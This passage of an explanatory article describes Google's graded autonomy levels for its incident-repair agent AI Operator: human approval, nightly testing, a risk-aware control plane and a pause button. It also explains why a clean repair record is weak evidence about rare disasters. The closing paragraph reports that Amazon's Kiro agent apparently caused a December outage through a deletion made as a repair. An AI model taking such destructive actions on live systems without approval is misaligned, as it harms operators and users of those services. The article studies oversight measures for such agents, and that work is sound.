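| L2 | Also carries out repairs | Approve each repair first |
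| L3 | Approves and carries out well-defined repairs | Handle new or complicated incidents |
| L4 | Manages a whole incident, changing its approach if a repair fails | Set the limits |

Google's agent for incidents, AI Operator, works at L2 for critical operations and at L3 for minor incidents. To move up a level, an agent has to do well on specific kinds of incident, measured against repairs that human experts have verified. Google tests its agents every night on recent incidents and counts a repair as correct only if every detail matches, including the exact software version. If the control plane detects unusual risk, it sends the agent's request to a person. Engineers can also pause every agent at once with a "red button".

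However, a good record is weak evidence about rare disasters. If an agent completes 300 repairs without a serious error, its true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 repairs without a serious error, and Google would probably have replaced the model by then. The white paper mentions thousands of incidents but doesn't give AI Operator's success rate.

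Google's engineers want protections beyond an agent's record. They want tools that can't take down production by themselves, whoever uses them, and agents that have their own identities and temporary permissions instead of their developers' credentials. An agent's record would then mainly need to show that it chooses sensible repairs from a limited range.

Kiro had been generally available for about a month when the December outage happened, and Amazon hasn't described any track record that would have justified letting it repair live services alone. Under Google's scheme, Kiro would have started at a level where a person approves each repair. But a fault in a cost-reporting tool might count as a minor incident, which AI Operator may handle alone, and Amazon called the outage "extremely limited". The risk came from the repair, so the scheme would have worked in December only if it had assessed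 the risk of the deletion separately from the fault, as Google says its control plane does.
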